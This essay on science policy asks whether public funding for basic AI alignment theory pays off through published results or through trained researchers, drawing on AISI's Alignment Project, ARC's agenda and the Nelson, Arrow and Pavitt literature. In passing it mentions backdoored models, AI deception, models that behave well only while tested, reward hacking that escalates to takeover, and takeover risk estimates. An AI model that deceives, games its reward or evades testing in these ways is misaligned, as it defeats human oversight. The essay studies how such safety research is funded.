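# Trained Researchers as the Main Return on Publicly Funded Basic Research in Alignment

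## Background: basic research in alignment and who pays for it

Basic research is done to understand something, without a particular application in view. Governments pay for much of it, partly because private firms have little reason to, and science policy scholars have argued for decades about how its benefits reach the rest of society. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight, now includes basic research, which has begun to receive some public funding.

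Suppose a government pays a mathematician and two doctoral students for three years to work on a theory of agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. The group publishes a theorem that no AI developer ever uses. One of the students later leads applied safety work at a company, checking models for dangerous behaviour before release. Did the grant succeed, and if so, how?

Someone who judges grants by their findings will probably call this one a failure, or at least say it is too early to tell, since theorems sometimes find a use decades later. Others judge grants by the people they train and will point to the student. This fits the argument of the science-policy scholars Keith Pavitt, Ammon Salter and Ben Martin that trained people carry much of the value of publicly funded research into society. A critic could agree that the student matters and still object to the method,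 because a government that wanted a leader for applied safety work could have trained one on applied safety problems from the start, as fellowship programmes do. All these judgements depend on what would have happened without the funding, because a student good enough for the doctorate might have ended up in the same job anyway.

The theorem is codified knowledge, which is written down in forms such as papers, proofs and code so that others can use it. Anyone who can read the paper has it. The student took mostly tacit knowledge to the company, the skill and judgement that people pass on by working together. Three years beside a good mathematician might teach a student which definitions will fail, or where a plausible proof sketch is likely to hide a gap, and hardly anyone writes this down. Publications, graduates, instruments and professional networks are all channels, the routes by which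 research benefits those outside it.

Economists would call the theorem and the trained student joint products, like wool and mutton, because the same spending produces both and can't be divided between them. A funder that counts only the theorem will therefore undervalue the grant. But the student's training doesn't necessarily justify the cost, since a cheaper scheme might have provided it without the theorem.

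### Two fields of alignment theory

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is and how it reasons, decides and represents goals. One of its problems starts from the Solomonoff inductor, an ideal learner that treats every computer program as a possible account of how its surroundings behave. A program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so an account that is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times as likely. Theorists can prove things about such a learner, but nobody can build one, because no computer can finish weighing every possible program, so a safety proof about it does not carry over to a system on real hardware.

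*Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), poses the open problem of finding a narrower language for writing down hypotheses. An agent using that language should be able to compute its best plan and its expected regret, which is the reward it loses by having to learn the truth instead of knowing it from the start. The computation time should be polynomial in the length ℓ of the description, growing like ℓ² or ℓ³ rather than 2^ℓ.

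Researchers in interpretability theory try to explain in general terms how trained neural networks represent and compute things. Suppose they can draw a diagram of a dozen boxes that describes how a model reaches its decisions, but cannot explain what goes on inside each box. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* formalizes the question of when such a diagram is good enough to trust, treating the diagram as a small circuit and the boxes as unexplained functions that the circuit calls. One question there is about backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently on one particular input. Theorists have results on how hard backdoors are to detect, but these might change if the top level of the model is small, because encryption, which is one way to hide things, mostly needs large circuits.

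Building tools to inspect one model is separate from interpretability theory. AISI's agenda also has a heading for this work, and the first topic in UK AISI's *Interpretability* is lie detection, which means finding out from a model's internals whether it is deceiving its users. A working lie detector for one model would be very useful, but it would count as interpretability theory only if it came with an account of why the method should work on other models.

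The two example problems fit the definition of basic research only imperfectly. The people who work on them hope to make AI safer, so the field has a purpose. But nobody can name a product that would use a polynomial-time language for hypotheses, and in that sense the work has no particular application. The boundary between basic and applied research is loose, and a funder can turn a basic project into an applied one by asking for usable outputs.

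### The Alignment Project

AISI's grant fund, the Alignment Project, is the clearest case of a government paying for this kind of work. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing resources. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then worked with a "research sponsor" from AISI to improve their proposals, and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the revised proposals.

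UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The shortlist had 101 proposals, and 60 received funding, about one in thirteen applications. By then, new backers had added £12 million, bringing the fund to £27 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the first round at over £27 million for over 60 projects, or around £450,000 each. That is enough for a small team for a couple of years, but far too little for a new institute.

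The agenda poses questions for particular disciplines, which UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The theoretical end includes computational complexity theory, learning theory, economic theory and game theory. UK AISI wrote in its launch post that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

Many of the complexity questions concern debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two systems argue, and a judge with less ability or less computing power decides between them. For one version, prover-estimator debate, theorists have proved that when both sides play their best strategies, most of the prover's claims are correct. But the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, and AISI asks researchers to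 prove that exponential time is unavoidable or find a counterexample. The learning theory questions include why separate training runs of the same architecture can reach different solutions, some that memorise and others that generalise, and whether anyone can detect the difference early enough to intervene.

Some of the awards are theoretical. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford, *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment*, will formulate a general model of how training can produce a dangerous AI system. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of advanced AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which should make its results easier to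 predict. Other awards lean towards building systems. For example, the non-profit LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

The fund's future is less certain than its first round suggested. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round for that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August UK AISI had changed its notice to applicants to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason and does not appear to have announced a successor since.

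### Public, philanthropic and company money

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency for ambitious research, runs another publicly funded programme, called Safeguarded AI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported its budget as £59 million, almost four times the Alignment Project's opening sum. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, Safeguarded AI's teams include specialists in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. In Canada, the research organisation CIFAR funded four Canadian researchers' projects under the Alignment Project, through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Two of the four work at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, and Amii (2026) reported funding of $165,000 each for one year, with the option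 of a second. Both use statistical methods, and one applies them to failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them.

Philanthropists, however, pay for much of alignment theory. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, by Transformer's count. (Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.) In 2026 it made a much larger grant to Resolution, a new non-profit that does theory-led alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on the non-profit's hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the organisation's biggest grant in AI technical safety. The base alone is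 about three times the Alignment Project's total funding. None of these totals separates theory from experiment, so any figure for theory alone would be a guess.

Public and philanthropic alignment efforts also share people. Resolution said at its launch that its founders came from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to alignment, and from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. Some of the people who gave out public grants for alignment theory in 2025 now do the research themselves with a philanthropist's money. It is unclear whether their move was related to AISI's change of plan.

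Companies help fund the public programme itself, the Alignment Project. Its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, alongside charities and the British, Canadian and Australian governments. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money that arrived after the launch. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said it gave the money because today's alignment methods might not scale as expected, in which case the field would need outsiders doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". Businesses can also apply for support, which they may receive as venture capital in exchange for shares. "Publicly funded" is therefore best taken to mean funded for a public benefit, whoever supplies the money. Counting only taxpayers' money would exclude part of the programme that governments present as their main effort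 on alignment.

### Whether funders count training

The Alignment Project does not list training among its aims. AISI scores proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver, and under actionability it wants "clear, tangible outputs". UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists the accepted deliverables as research papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes. AISI will not pay for "training and development" because it says teams should already have the skills they need.

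A grant can pay doctoral students for work on the project, but UK AISI says that the money is not meant to cover a full four-year PhD, and a student cannot lead an application without an employment contract at the host institution. Projects should last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months when AISI pays directly, so the three-year grant to a mathematician and two students would be an awkward fit. If it were funded, the final report would cover findings, deliverables and "overall impact", but it would be written too early to include a student's job five years later.

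AISI cares about more than papers. It describes expanding the field as an international priority, and it invites established researchers who have never thought about alignment to apply. Each project has a research sponsor, typically with monthly calls, which the government described in its press release as "ongoing academic mentorship". This can pass on tacit knowledge, but to people who are already researchers. Career changers with little research experience are less likely to win a grant.

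AISI's separate Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, likewise seeks proposals for research that would not otherwise occur, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. It does not ask whether a person would otherwise have entered the field.

Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council, which funds physics and astronomy, requires any studentship on its grants to include training in the relevant research methods and in broader skills, according to STFC's *Staff and investigator costs*. Philanthropists tend to budget for training separately. In 2025, Open Philanthropy filed under "capacity building" a grant of about $1 million for ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering for people who want to work on alignment, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Companies sometimes pay for a student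 directly. In the autumn of 2026, a firm called Mace AI funded a doctoral student in interpretability and safety at the University of Virginia, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*.

Doctoral training centres, which admit PhD students in cohorts, come closest among public schemes to treating trained researchers as the main output. UKRI, the umbrella body for the research councils, said in guidance for its 2023 call for AI centres that companies and other partners could help design a centre, pay part of the cost of studentships and supervise students jointly with the university (UKRI, 2023). UKRI also backs the Alignment Project, whose grants cannot be spent on training.

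## The view that published results are the main return

The Alignment Project pays for papers, code and prototypes and leaves training to others. Economists had worked out a justification for this kind of funding by the early 1960s. Richard Nelson set it out in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow derived it from the general theory of markets in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

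### Why private funders buy too little

Arrow treats research as the production of information, which is expensive to discover but very cheap to pass on. If passing it on costs nothing, everyone who can use it should have it for free, since withholding it saves nothing. But a researcher who gives the results away earns nothing from them.

Selling them is difficult too. Any buyer can copy the information and sell it on, so the seller's monopoly may not outlast the first sale. Buyers can't tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Patents solve only part of this, because a firm that uses an idea in a product reveals some of it, and employees take what they know to other firms. (Arrow counts those job moves as a leak. For people who think training is the main return, they are the benefit.)

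The problem is worst for basic research, because its results mostly serve as material for further research. Suppose someone discovers that a certain metal resists heat. A patent could make manufacturers pay to use that property. But another inventor may use the discovery by testing related metals, and others may profit from what that inventor finds. In principle they should all pay the original discoverer, but no patent system could keep track of the debts. Research is also risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Arrow concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, especially basic research, and that governments or other bodies that do not depend on profit should make up the shortfall.

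Nelson reached the same conclusion and put more weight on unexpected discoveries. His example is Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera and later found that a fresh dose, which should have killed them, did them no harm. A firm can profit from an accident like that only if it sells something the discovery applies to, so firms with many products have more reason to pay for basic research than firms with one. Albuquerque (2008) notes in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of Nelson's paper, that Nelson thought universities were the best place for basic research because they want to spread their results quickly.

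Suppose, using invented figures, that a general method for checking AI models would cost £10 million to develop. It would save five large developers £4 million each and five small ones £1 million each, or £25 million in all. No developer will pay for it alone, because it would spend £10 million to save at most £4 million while its rivals copied the method.

Now suppose an independent laboratory could get a perfect patent and sell licences. At £4 million each, the five large developers would buy, and the laboratory would receive £20 million. At £1 million each, all ten would buy, but it would receive £10 million. It therefore charges £4 million, and the small developers go without a method that would have cost nothing to share. If the project had an even chance of working, the laboratory's expected income would be £10 million, the same as its cost, and a cautious laboratory would drop it.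 The expected total benefit to all ten developers would still be £12.5 million.

| Who pays the £10 million | Return to whoever pays | Benefit to all developers |
|---|---|---|
| One large developer, whose rivals copy the method | £4 million | £25 million, but the developer won't pay |
| A laboratory with a perfect patent | £20 million | £20 million |
| A government that publishes the method | None directly | £25 million |

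Trained people hardly appear in this account. Arrow called the combination of research and teaching at universities "something of a lucky accident" for the economy.

### What alignment theorists expect a result to do

The argument applies to alignment with little change. A researcher who joins one developer does little for the other nine, but all ten can use a published proof or general method at once. Developers may also have less reason to pay than in the example, because a company whose system caused a disaster would bear only part of the damage.

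The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on interpretability theory, clearly aims at the result itself. ARC expects today's training methods to produce badly misaligned systems if developers scale them up far enough, and it wants a better method ready beforehand. Its researchers reject any proposed method once they can think of a plausible way it could eventually fail. This lets them rule out most ideas without building anything, though ARC accepts that they may miss methods that rely on some helpful feature of real models.

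*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, describes the result ARC is aiming for. Ordinary testing is likely to miss rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion conversations, a million test conversations will almost certainly not reveal it. ARC hopes to estimate the chance of catastrophe from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without having to see a failure. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate.

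ARC calls estimates of this kind mechanistic, and its researcher uses a problem from number theory to show how they differ from sampling. Each whole number up to 2^30, or about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and their scores add up to +40, sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that the scores balance out and that one number's score is no guide to another's. The 1,000 checked numbers then affect only their own share of the total, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. For a model that might behave well only while someone is testing it, ARC does not want to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen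 behaviour.

ARC already has an algorithm that does this for the average output of one simple type of neural network with random weights, using less computation than sampling. The researcher thinks academics in different fields could extend it to the kinds of system they know best, which would suit a grant programme. Other parts of the plan are much less developed. The next step is to identify the structure that training puts into a model, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this. ARC also has not settled what behaviour developers should train the model towards.

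UK AISI expects a good theory to make other problems easier. Its complexity theory agenda gives the example of entropy, the measure of uncertainty that made information theory much more tractable, and UK AISI suspects that AI security has similar concepts that no one has yet formalised. In learning theory, it wants researchers to find out what shapes a model's learning and turn those factors into "levers of control".

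A separate agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, is more specific about what a theorem should provide. The team wants asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs about what a training method achieves in the limit. Such a proof might show that a system succeeds in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random, but a capable AI system might be able to choose where they occur, in which case even a one-in-a-million failure rate gives little assurance. The team therefore expects a guarantee to be one part of a safety case, the full argument that a system is safe, alongside other kinds of evidence.

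Negative results can also be useful. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, told UK AISI's alignment conference that he looks for barriers that hold even in the best case, and then for practical strategies that avoid them. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) contrasted this approach with work on particular families of models. An impossibility proof fits the Nelson and Arrow argument well because it could keep every developer from trying something hopeless, but nobody could sell it.

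### Pavitt's objections

Keith Pavitt thought economists had misunderstood what basic research produces. Pavitt (1996), in *National policies for technical change*, pointed out that Nelson and Arrow had implicitly assumed a closed economy. If results are nearly free to reuse, they are nearly free for foreigners too, so a country could save money by relying on other countries' papers. Yet Pavitt (2002), in *Knowledge about knowledge since Nelson & Winter*, observed that many small countries in north-western Europe do more basic research than the United States, relative to their size. South Korea and Taiwan published far more papers as they grew richer, although on this theory they could have kept copying.

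Many companies also publish their results, which would be strange if results were the valuable part. Pavitt reported in 1996 that firms produced about 9% of American journal papers. Large European and Japanese firms in chemicals and electronics each published more than 200 papers a year and sometimes as many as 500, about as many as a medium-sized university.

His third piece of evidence came from patents, which list the earlier work they relate to. The average American patent granted in 1994 cited 10.9 other patents, 0.9 papers in refereed journals and 0.7 other sources, so journals supplied 7.2% of the citations. Universities wrote about 70% of American journal papers, which brings their share of the citations down to roughly 5%, while academic research made up about 17% of all spending on research and development. From these figures, Pavitt concluded that academic research contributed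 less than a third of what its share of spending would suggest. Nearly half of the citations to journals came from the chemicals industry, while makers of aircraft, motor vehicles and machinery hardly cited journals at all.

Pavitt argued that most useful knowledge is tacit and travels with people, so other countries cannot acquire it just by reading papers. Firms, in his view, publish to attract the academics whose skills they want to draw on. He concluded that the main case for public funding is that it trains problem-solvers.

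### Firms, countries and alignment

These objections are weaker for alignment theory than for chemistry in the 1990s. Arrow's argument can partly explain why firms publish, since a firm that can't capture the value of a basic result loses little by giving it away. But it doesn't explain why the firm paid for the research. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project raises the same question, because OpenAI's rivals can read whatever the project publishes. OpenAI says it wants independent work, which is a reason to want the results, but it may also hope to get to know the researchers.

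Free riding looks like a problem in alignment. Every country would benefit from a safer training method, whoever paid for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. The small sums that governments have spent so far are consistent with this, as is Britain's effort to bring Canada and Australia into the fund. This evidence is weak, though, because governments might spend little on a new field for many other reasons.

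### What patent citations miss

Patents cite what their authors or examiners think relevant, which rarely includes old science. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, traces radio back through Marconi and Hertz to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and adds that much of the science industry uses is relatively old. He also argues that strong science helps inventors see which approaches are promising and which are probably dead ends. Patents don't record the dead ends that engineers avoid. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) likewise emphasises the guidance that open research gives private research, rather than the products that spin off from open research.

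Patents can also cite papers indirectly, through other patents. If each of the 10.9 patents that a typical patent cites also cited 0.9 papers, the typical patent would indirectly cite nearly ten papers, compared with fewer than one directly. This is a rough estimate because some of those papers would be the same. It is also unclear why a citation to a patent should count as much as a citation to a paper that opened up a field.

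Patents are close to useless for measuring how much AI developers would gain from alignment theory, because a developer could adopt a training method from a published proof without patenting anything. Pavitt himself warned in 1996 that the usual research statistics were missing much of the progress in software. Surveys and other statistical tests may do better.

### Long delays

Patents granted in 1994 could not show later uses of the research. Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s, and Marconi applied for his radio patent in 1896. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology policy, a Stanford study of the pharmaceutical industry similarly found that returns on public basic research were substantial but might take longer than most state and local leaders expected.

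Delays like these are harder to accept in alignment than in physics or pharmacology. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If that happens, he expects efforts to slow things down to gain months or years, not decades. A theorem that took thirty years to find a use would then be too late to help. Researchers at ARC, the organisation he returned to lead, already use AI for much of their technical work, which may shorten the wait.

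Some critics of public funding doubt that theory precedes technology. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses one of them, Terence Kealey, who points out that metallurgy developed because steel had become important and that computer science came after computers. If alignment is similar, theorists should wait until they can study dangerous systems directly. But the article also gives striking cases where science came first, and Christiano doesn't expect waiting to help. He thinks a model that hacks a website to earn a reward only has to become smarter, with no conceptually new step, to become one that tries to take over a government, so researchers can work on the problem now.

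### Rare, very large results

The best reply to Pavitt is that rare, very valuable results can make the average return high even if most grants produce nothing. Suppose that each of 60 grants, costing £27 million in total, has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a result worth £10 billion and otherwise produces nothing. There is a 74% chance that all 60 fail, but the programme's average return is 60 × £10 billion ÷ 200, or £3 billion, over a hundred times its cost. Anyone who judged the programme by its typical grant, or by counting citations a few years later, would probably cancel it.

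Alignment may be an extreme case of this, because a sound theory could prevent so much harm. Christiano calls ARC's project a gamble, with about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. It depends on every behaviour of a neural network having an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also depends on finding that explanation being not much harder than producing the behaviour by training, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

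The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so even if a takeover cost only one year's output, cutting the risk by 0.4 percentage points would be worth more than $400 billion. If Christiano's estimate were a hundred times too high, the figure would still be over $4 billion, about 25 times the $160 million that Resolution received.

This reasoning is weak because it works for almost any project whose backers can claim a small chance of a huge success. An essay published by OpenMind argues that science in general does bring unexpected benefits, but that a government can't use them to decide how much to spend or which field to fund. Christiano runs ARC and was recruiting for it when he gave his estimate, and outsiders have no obvious way to check it. He does say that if the bet fails, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would make it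 easier to judge than most long shots. A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an earlier overview, preferred a safer bet, in which ARC would work with other interpretability researchers on better assumptions for analysing models and stop treating its approach as the foundation of a "universal theory of interpretability". An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far.

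High stakes alone don't favour results over people, either. If preventing a catastrophe is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a trained person who helps prevent one is also worth a great deal. A result has the advantage only because every developer can use it at the same time, and in alignment that may not happen automatically. The method in the numerical example saved money for whoever adopted it. A method for making a model safer may cost money or make the model less capable, and ARC hopes only that these drawbacks will be "manageable". Some developers might not use such a method even if it were free to obtain. Those that want to use it will need staff who understand the theory well enough to apply it to their own systems, and this work would be demanding under ARC's plan, which involves monitoring a model throughout its training.

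## The view that trained people are the main return

A developer that wants to apply a difficult theory needs staff who have worked on it, or on something close to it. Keith Pavitt and his colleagues at the Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at the University of Sussex thought the same was true of most of industry. They argued that firms gained from public research largely by hiring the people it trained and by knowing the people who did it. The strength of their claim varied a good deal, sometimes between two pieces by the same author.

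### How strong the claim is

Pavitt (1991) began *What makes basic research economically useful?* by arguing that economists and policymakers paid too much attention to the few sciences whose findings lead directly to technology, and too little to the many whose skills contribute to most technologies. An aircraft maker, for example, may never use a mathematician's theorems but still benefit from hiring the mathematician's students. This is a reason to fund many fields, but at that point Pavitt had not yet compared the value of the students with the value of the theorems.

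Five years later, in *National policies for technical change*, he made the bolder proposal that basic research is economically useful because it provides skills, mostly tacit ones, rather than information that firms can apply. He said this alternative deserved "serious consideration" and cited studies in which businesspeople gave less weight to discoveries and ideas than to trained researchers, better instruments and techniques, background knowledge and membership of professional networks.

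In an article for Times Higher Education, Pavitt wrote, without his earlier hedge, that "all the evidence" showed the main thing business got from basic research was the expertise to solve complex problems. But trained researchers were only one of four parts of that expertise, alongside the instruments, background knowledge and networks on his earlier list. A firm that calls an old contact at a university for advice, for example, is using expertise without hiring anybody. So even in his strongest wording, Pavitt did not claim that graduates by themselves were the main return.

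*Talent not technology* (Salter, D'Este and colleagues, 2000), whose eight authors included Pavitt and Ben Martin, recommended directing publicly funded research increasingly towards developing students' skills. At the time, the British government wanted a 50% increase in the number of start-up companies coming out of universities, and the team thought universities were generally poor at commerce. The "technology" in the title meant the spin-out companies and other commercial ventures that ministers were asking for. Most alignment theory has no commercial product, so the slogan doesn't settle whether the field's papers or its people are worth more. The team did call publications a "very partial" measure of how well a research system performs.

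A year later Salter and Martin (2001), in *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research*, were more cautious. They sorted the benefits into six kinds and found that their importance apparently varied with the scientific field, the technology and the industry, which ruled out any simple model. They wanted to extend Nelson and Arrow's argument for public funding rather than replace it. Yet according to the note beside the paper in Sussex's online repository, it persuaded policymakers and scholars to see the benefit as "talent not technology". In a separate study for the Treasury, according to Times Higher Education, Martin and Salter's group called skilled graduates one of the major channels for these benefits.

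Pavitt went furthest in 2002, when he rested the case for public support on training problem-solvers. In a conference abstract, *Should developing countries publicly support basic research?*, he compared two assumptions about what basic research mainly produces. If it mainly produces information, a small or poor country should give it low priority, because the country can read the results for free. If it mainly produces trained people, that reason no longer applies. Pavitt judged the second assumption "closer to the truth", though both are simplifications.

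Pavitt also wrote that there was perhaps a danger that "the pendulum has swung too far" toward his own side of the argument. Because tacit knowledge passes between people who meet, policymakers had concluded that they should build regional clusters on the model of Silicon Valley. Pavitt thought clusters mattered, but he argued that Stanford serves many places besides Silicon Valley, that successful clusters have important links outside their region, and that putting firms next to each other does not create a cluster. He wanted more evidence on how far and how fast different kinds of knowledge travel. The evidence he had showed, surprisingly, that firms found foreign university knowledge the hardest foreign knowledge to acquire, even though it is supposed to be free to everyone. He suspected that joining a foreign academic network took more time and money than buying commercial know-how.

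The argument is still current in British policy. In June 2025 a British Academy working group complained that a fixation on spin-outs overlooked the talent that universities produce, according to Times Higher Education's *Innovation policy ‘should focus on talent as much as spin-outs’*. The article also quoted Nightingale, one of the eight authors from 2000, who called talent the main value of universities. The British Academy's *Generating coherent and effective R&D and innovation policies* lists Salter among the group's members, but says that members did not necessarily endorse all of it. So a good part of the support for this view, over more than thirty years, comes from a small group of people who worked together at SPRU. That doesn't make them wrong, but their publications do not independently confirm each other.

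### The seven channels

Martin and Tang (2007), in *The benefits from publicly funded research*, reviewed the earlier SPRU work and newer studies, and divided the benefits into seven channels. The alignment examples in this table are invented.

| Channel | How it benefits people outside the research | What it might look like in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Useful knowledge | Firms use the findings | A developer adopts a training method from a published proof |
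| 2. Skilled graduates and researchers | Employers hire people whom researchers have taught | A doctoral student in agent foundations joins a safety team |
| 3. Instruments and methods | Others adopt tools that researchers built for their own use | Engineers use a theorist's software for tracing a model's computations |
| 4. Networks | Firms get advice through researchers' contacts | A developer asks a complexity theorist whether a guarantee can hold |
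| 5. Problem-solving capacity | Researchers and their former students help with unfamiliar problems | A theorist finds the hole in a company's safety case |
| 6. New firms | Researchers start companies | Two interpretability researchers set up a firm that audits models |
| 7. Social knowledge | Research on people and institutions informs decisions | An economist explains why rival developers neglect safety |

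The number seven is partly a matter of convention. Salter and Martin had six categories, and so did Harvey Brooks, a Harvard scholar whose list of the ways science contributes to technology put the development of human skills fourth. Martin and Tang suspected that their own list left some out, such as the way an outstanding research group can attract multinational companies to a region.

One project often produces benefits through several channels. Martin and Tang's case studies include Autosub, an unmanned submarine from the National Oceanography Centre at Southampton. Researchers used it to explore the sea beneath Antarctic ice, and Halliburton licensed the technology for oil and gas work. Martin and Tang classified it under instruments, useful knowledge and problem-solving, but not skilled graduates, although a team from 14 British institutions worked on it and some members presumably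 gained new skills. The training was easy to miss because the case study was about a vehicle.

The channels also overlap, so any ranking depends on how each benefit is classified. A graduate who solves a hard problem for an employer could count under channel 2 or channel 5. If she uses a technique from her old laboratory, the benefit could also count under channel 3, and if the answer was in a paper that only she knew to look for, it could count under channel 1. Recruitment looks much more important if all of this is credited to graduates than if it is split among the four channels.

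### What graduates bring

According to Martin and Tang, new graduates who go into industry bring five things with them:

- knowledge of recent scientific research
- the skills to carry out research and develop new ideas
- the ability to use knowledge in new and powerful ways
- skill with advanced instruments and techniques
- the ability to solve complex problems.

Suppose a company hires a student who spent three years on the theory of hidden backdoors in AI models. She knows which results exist, though in principle the company could have learned that from published papers. She can also turn a manager's vague worry into a question with a definite answer, and she may notice that a theorem about encryption limits what the company's monitoring software can detect. If existing research doesn't cover the problem, she has some idea how to start.

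Postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers also move between universities and industry. Martin and Tang note that there are fewer of them, but that they bring much more of these skills. They cite Zellner's finding that scientists who moved into industry mainly took with them elements of the knowledge behind the problem-solving strategies of basic research, and mostly did not apply the latest theory. If that holds in alignment, a funder can conclude little about a researcher's usefulness from the fact that no developer uses her theorem.

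Martin and Tang think graduates acquire the five things because their teachers also do research, mostly with public money. This is easy to believe about recent findings, which take years to reach textbooks. The case is stronger for tacit skills, since a supervisor who is still working on a problem can show the student failed attempts that no textbook records. Pavitt drew the same conclusion for postgraduates in his newspaper article, saying that the most productive investment was world-class research with close links to postgraduate teaching. *Talent not technology*, from SPRU, argued that industry would get these benefits only if the same institutions did both the research and the training.

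Martin and Tang assert this link but do not test it by comparing graduates of research-active departments with graduates of other departments. Good students may choose departments with famous researchers, so they may already have had some of the skill when they arrived. The argument also doesn't show that the teachers' research has to be *basic*, since a supervisor who works on practical problems can show students failed attempts too. Martin and Tang come closest to addressing this when they discuss student projects in industry. They accept that these projects teach useful practical skills, but warn against letting them crowd out more generic and longer-lasting ones.

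Martin and Tang report that many studies suggest recruitment is the most important way firms benefit from basic research, and they conclude that there is "much evidence" that it matters more to industry than new knowledge built directly into products. Elsewhere they describe tacit knowledge as "equally important" to codified knowledge. Both statements can be true, because recruits also bring codified knowledge and tacit knowledge also spreads through networks, but each alone gives a different impression of how much people matter. Martin and Tang add that the balance varies by field, technology and industry, and that no formal, rigorous comparison of the channels is possible because some are harder to measure than the first channel.

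Their ranking also reflects what firms gain. A manager may value a good recruit far more than a paper that rivals can also read, even if the paper does more for the industry as a whole, and alignment research is done for that wider benefit.

### The poaching problem

Pavitt argued in *National policies for technical change* that firms cannot be left to pay for research training, even though they value trained people, because a firm cannot fully benefit from teaching skills to researchers who can then leave. He called this the "final and most important" justification for public subsidy, ahead of the uncertainty that Nelson had stressed and a country's wish to attract the laboratories of multinational firms.

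In an invented example, an untrained worker produces £40,000 of value a year, and competition sets her wage at £40,000. A year of training costs £25,000 and raises her output to £70,000 a year for the next three years. The training is worthwhile because it adds 3 × £30,000 = £90,000 of value. Her employer pays for it and hopes to keep her wage at £40,000, but a rival that would also get £70,000 of work out of her offers £50,000. The two firms outbid each other until her wage reaches £70,000. Her wage then equals the value of her work, so the employer can't recover the £25,000 it spent on training.

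If a trained worker is worth y to rival firms, they bid her wage up to y. The firm that trained her then earns y − y = 0 from her work, so it never recovers the cost of training her. Every firm can foresee this, so none of them pays for the training.

The economist Gary Becker had already answered this argument in the 1960s. In the example, the £90,000 goes to the worker, so she has good reason to pay for the training herself, which she can do by accepting a wage of £15,000 during the training year. The firm gets £40,000 of work, spends £25,000 on training and £15,000 on wages, and breaks even. She gives up £25,000 and gains £90,000. On Becker's account, poaching causes no shortage of training, and doctoral students and apprentices pay for their skills by accepting low wages.

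Becker's reply depends on trainees being able to pay. A trainee may not be able to live on £15,000 for a year, and a bank is unlikely to lend her the rest against a research career that might not happen. If the training cost £50,000 instead, she would have to pay her employer £10,000 for the year. A public stipend can solve this, but so could a public loan.

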